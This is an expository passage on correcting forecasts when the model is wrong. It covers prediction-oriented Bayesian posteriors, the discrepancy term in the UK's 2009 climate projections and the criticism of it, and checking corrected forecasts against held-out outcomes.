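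McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, changed the goal of the fit. Ordinary Bayesian fitting is equivalent to choosing the distribution of θ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

the average over θ of [−(1/n) × the sum of log f(xᵢ|θ)] + (the divergence from the prior)/n.

This scores each parameter value separately and then averages the scores. In a large sample, the lowest score therefore comes from putting all the probability on the single best value. The new method averages the forecasts first and scores the result:

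−(1/n) × the sum of log[the average over θ of f(xᵢ|θ)] + (the divergence from the prior)/n.

The fair coin from earlier shows how the two formulas differ. The model allows only a 25% or a 75% chance of heads. Each value has a long-run average score of 0.837 per toss, so under the first formula every mixture of the two also scores 0.837, and equal weights have no advantage. Under the second formula, equal weights give heads a probability of 50% and score 0.693, the best possible, so the posterior keeps both values however many tosses are observed.

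McLatchie and colleagues also tried the method on a normal model whose variance is fixed at 1, so fitting can change only the centre. They used one data set that suited the model and three that didn't. Ordinary methods concentrated on a single centre every time, while the new posterior did so only when the model was right.

We can work out one such case exactly. Suppose the model's variance is fixed at 1, and the data have a mean of 0 and a variance of 4. Ordinary fitting ends with a centre of 0 and a 90% interval of ±1.645, which covers only 59% of outcomes. The new posterior approaches a normal distribution of centres with variance 3. Adding the model's variance of 1 gives the correct total of 4, so the 90% interval widens to ±3.29 and covers 90% of outcomes. The method cannot correct a forecast that is already too wide, because averaging several centres can only widen it. If the data had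 a variance of 0.25, the method would end with one centre and 90% intervals that cover 99.9% of outcomes.

The method therefore assumes that some mixture of the model's versions is right, rather than a single version. McLatchie and colleagues proved that if this holds and the data are independent, the coverage approaches the stated level. Otherwise an error remains, though it may be small. They tested the method by predicting redshift, a measure related to distance, for about 78,000 galaxies and quasars. The coverage was much better than with ordinary fitting, whose intervals contained the true value less often than stated at levels above 90%.

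The resulting spread does not represent doubt about a fixed number, as it usually would, and this matters when a forecaster simulates long futures. The half-day rain model can reproduce the real frequencies of all three kinds of day if the chance of rain varies with a mean of 35% and a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. If the simulation draws a new chance for each day, the year's total of wet half-days has the correct standard deviation, about 15. If each ensemble member instead keeps one chance all year, as each random-walk member keeps its drift, the standard deviation is about 203.

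White, Bandy and Portone (2025), in *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties*, applied the same idea to physical models. They fitted a straight line to 40 noisy points from a curve, and made the curve bend more in each successive test. As the fit got worse, the prediction-oriented intervals widened but the ordinary ones hardly did. The prediction-oriented intervals were also wider when the curve was almost straight, so not all of their extra width reflected model error. In a model of a contaminant moving through groundwater that left out one kind of mixing, ordinary fitting gave wrong parameter values with high confidence. The prediction-oriented method gave less biased estimates and intervals that included the observations.

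The computation required is a serious obstacle for large models. In the straight-line example, estimating the new score from 100 parameter draws could produce an error of about 600%, compared with at most 20% for the ordinary score. An accurate estimate took 10,000 draws, and the computer has to repeat the estimate at every step of the fitting.

The extra spread also may not cover the true value outside the range of the data. For the simple machine, slopes from 0.54 to 0.65 match the work done at different efforts between 0.1 and 4. An ensemble of lines with those slopes predicts between 3.25 and 3.9 units of work at an effort of 6, but the real machine does 3.0.

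### The UK climate projections of 2009

The UKCP09 projections are a large practical test of the first two remedies. They gave probabilities for the British climate up to 2100 on a grid of 25-kilometre squares, and were intended for planning in areas such as transport, health care, water and coastal defence. In *Probabilistic Forecasting*, Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2013) give the example of a 50% probability that London's rainfall will fall by 20–30% by the 2080s under a medium path for emissions, and argue that nobody should treat such figures as probabilities to act on.

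The makers knew their model was imperfect, so they included a discrepancy term. Frigg describes how it was estimated in *Local High-Resolution Climate Projections*, a talk based partly on work with Leonard Smith and David Stainforth. The makers began with about 300 runs of HadCM3 and a related model, HadSM3. For each of 12 other climate models, they found the version of HadSM3 that resembled it most and calculated the remaining difference. They used the mean and covariances of these 12 differences to define a normal distribution for the discrepancy, which they added to the model's results.

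The calculation treats other models as stand-ins for the real climate. Its developers called the differences between models "a reasonable proxy" for their own model's errors relative to the world. In passages Frigg quotes, they argued that the average of many models represents the present climate better than any single model does, and that "the structural errors in different models can be taken to be independent".

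Frigg replies that an average can be more skilful than single models without being skilful, and that climate scientists widely acknowledge common errors. The variance formula supports the first point. Averaging 12 models reduces the error variance from C + V to C + V/12, so it helps whenever the models have some errors of their own. If C is four times V, averaging still reduces the error variance by 18%, even though most of the average's remaining error is shared.

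The shared error is a particular problem for this method because it cancels out when one model is compared with another. If all the models made London's future summers too dry by 10 percentage points, the error would not appear in any of the 12 comparisons, and the corrected projection would also be 10 points too dry. Frigg compares the method to correcting a Newtonian forecast of Mercury's orbit by studying other Newtonian models, which would share the error that astronomers found by observing Mercury.

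Frigg, Smith and Stainforth also question whether the model was informative enough about the real climate to justify the procedure. Frigg cites a comparison of 53 runs of HadCM3 with observations of 32 climate variables. On average, each run was between 5 and 8 standard deviations from the observations. This is strong evidence of model error, but weaker evidence that the model's projected changes are wrong, since a model that is always two degrees too cold could still predict the right amount of warming.

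The makers can defend the discrepancy term as a minimum allowance for structural error, because differences between models are evidence of that error and leaving them out would have produced a narrower, more misleading range. This doesn't justify reading the final percentages as complete probabilities, which would also require an estimate of the error that all the models share.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change made a rough allowance for such errors in its projections of global warming. In one high-emissions scenario, 90% of model results for 2100 lay between 2.6 and 4.8°C. The panel called this range only "likely", which it defines as a probability of at least 66%. It therefore used expert judgement to move up to 24 percentage points of probability outside the range, without calculating where they should go. Frigg points out that this allowance was for the global average temperature,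 which is easier to project than local rainfall.

Nobody could recalibrate the forecasts for the 2080s, because there were no outcomes to compare them with. A prediction-oriented fit would have had the same difficulty as with the simple machine, since it could only identify which versions of the model describe the climate observed so far.

### What supports the correction?

Each of these corrections is itself a model of the original model's error and can be wrong in the same ways. The *Discussion* of discrepancy terms in the documentation for mogp-emulator, a statistical software package, points out that a discrepancy has no true value. It is a simple description of an extremely complex difference. Its variance usually depends on further unknown parameters, which the forecaster has to learn from observations. When there are too few observations for that, the documentation's alternative is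 to use experts' beliefs.

Estimating a correction from too little data can make a forecast worse. In *Designing Multimodel Applications with Surrogate Forecast Systems* (2020), Smith, Du and Higgins combined four imperfect models of a simple chaotic system. They estimated the models' weights and the other settings of the combined forecast either from 2,048 past outcomes or from a small record like those in seasonal forecasting. With the small record, the weights were very uncertain, and useful models often got weights at or near zero. The settings estimated from small records also made the individual models' forecasts worse by several bits, and each bit lost halves the probability that a forecast gives to the actual outcome. The system was far simpler than the climate, but short records cause the same difficulty in climate forecasting.

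A forecaster could add a second correction for errors in the first, and a third for errors in the second. But the errors may not get smaller, and the forecaster has to estimate each new correction from the same data. This regress does no harm if forecasters can check the final forecast against outcomes. A weather service doesn't need a theory of why its correction works if the corrected intervals keep covering the stated share of new outcomes.

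That check needs outcomes that were not used to fit the model or the correction. With 100 steps of data, a forecaster might use 60 to fit the model, 20 to correct the intervals and 20 to test the result. Even if the corrected one-step intervals have 90% coverage, the coverage measured on 20 independent outcomes has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. For forecasts ten steps ahead, the last 20 steps allow only two non-overlapping tests.
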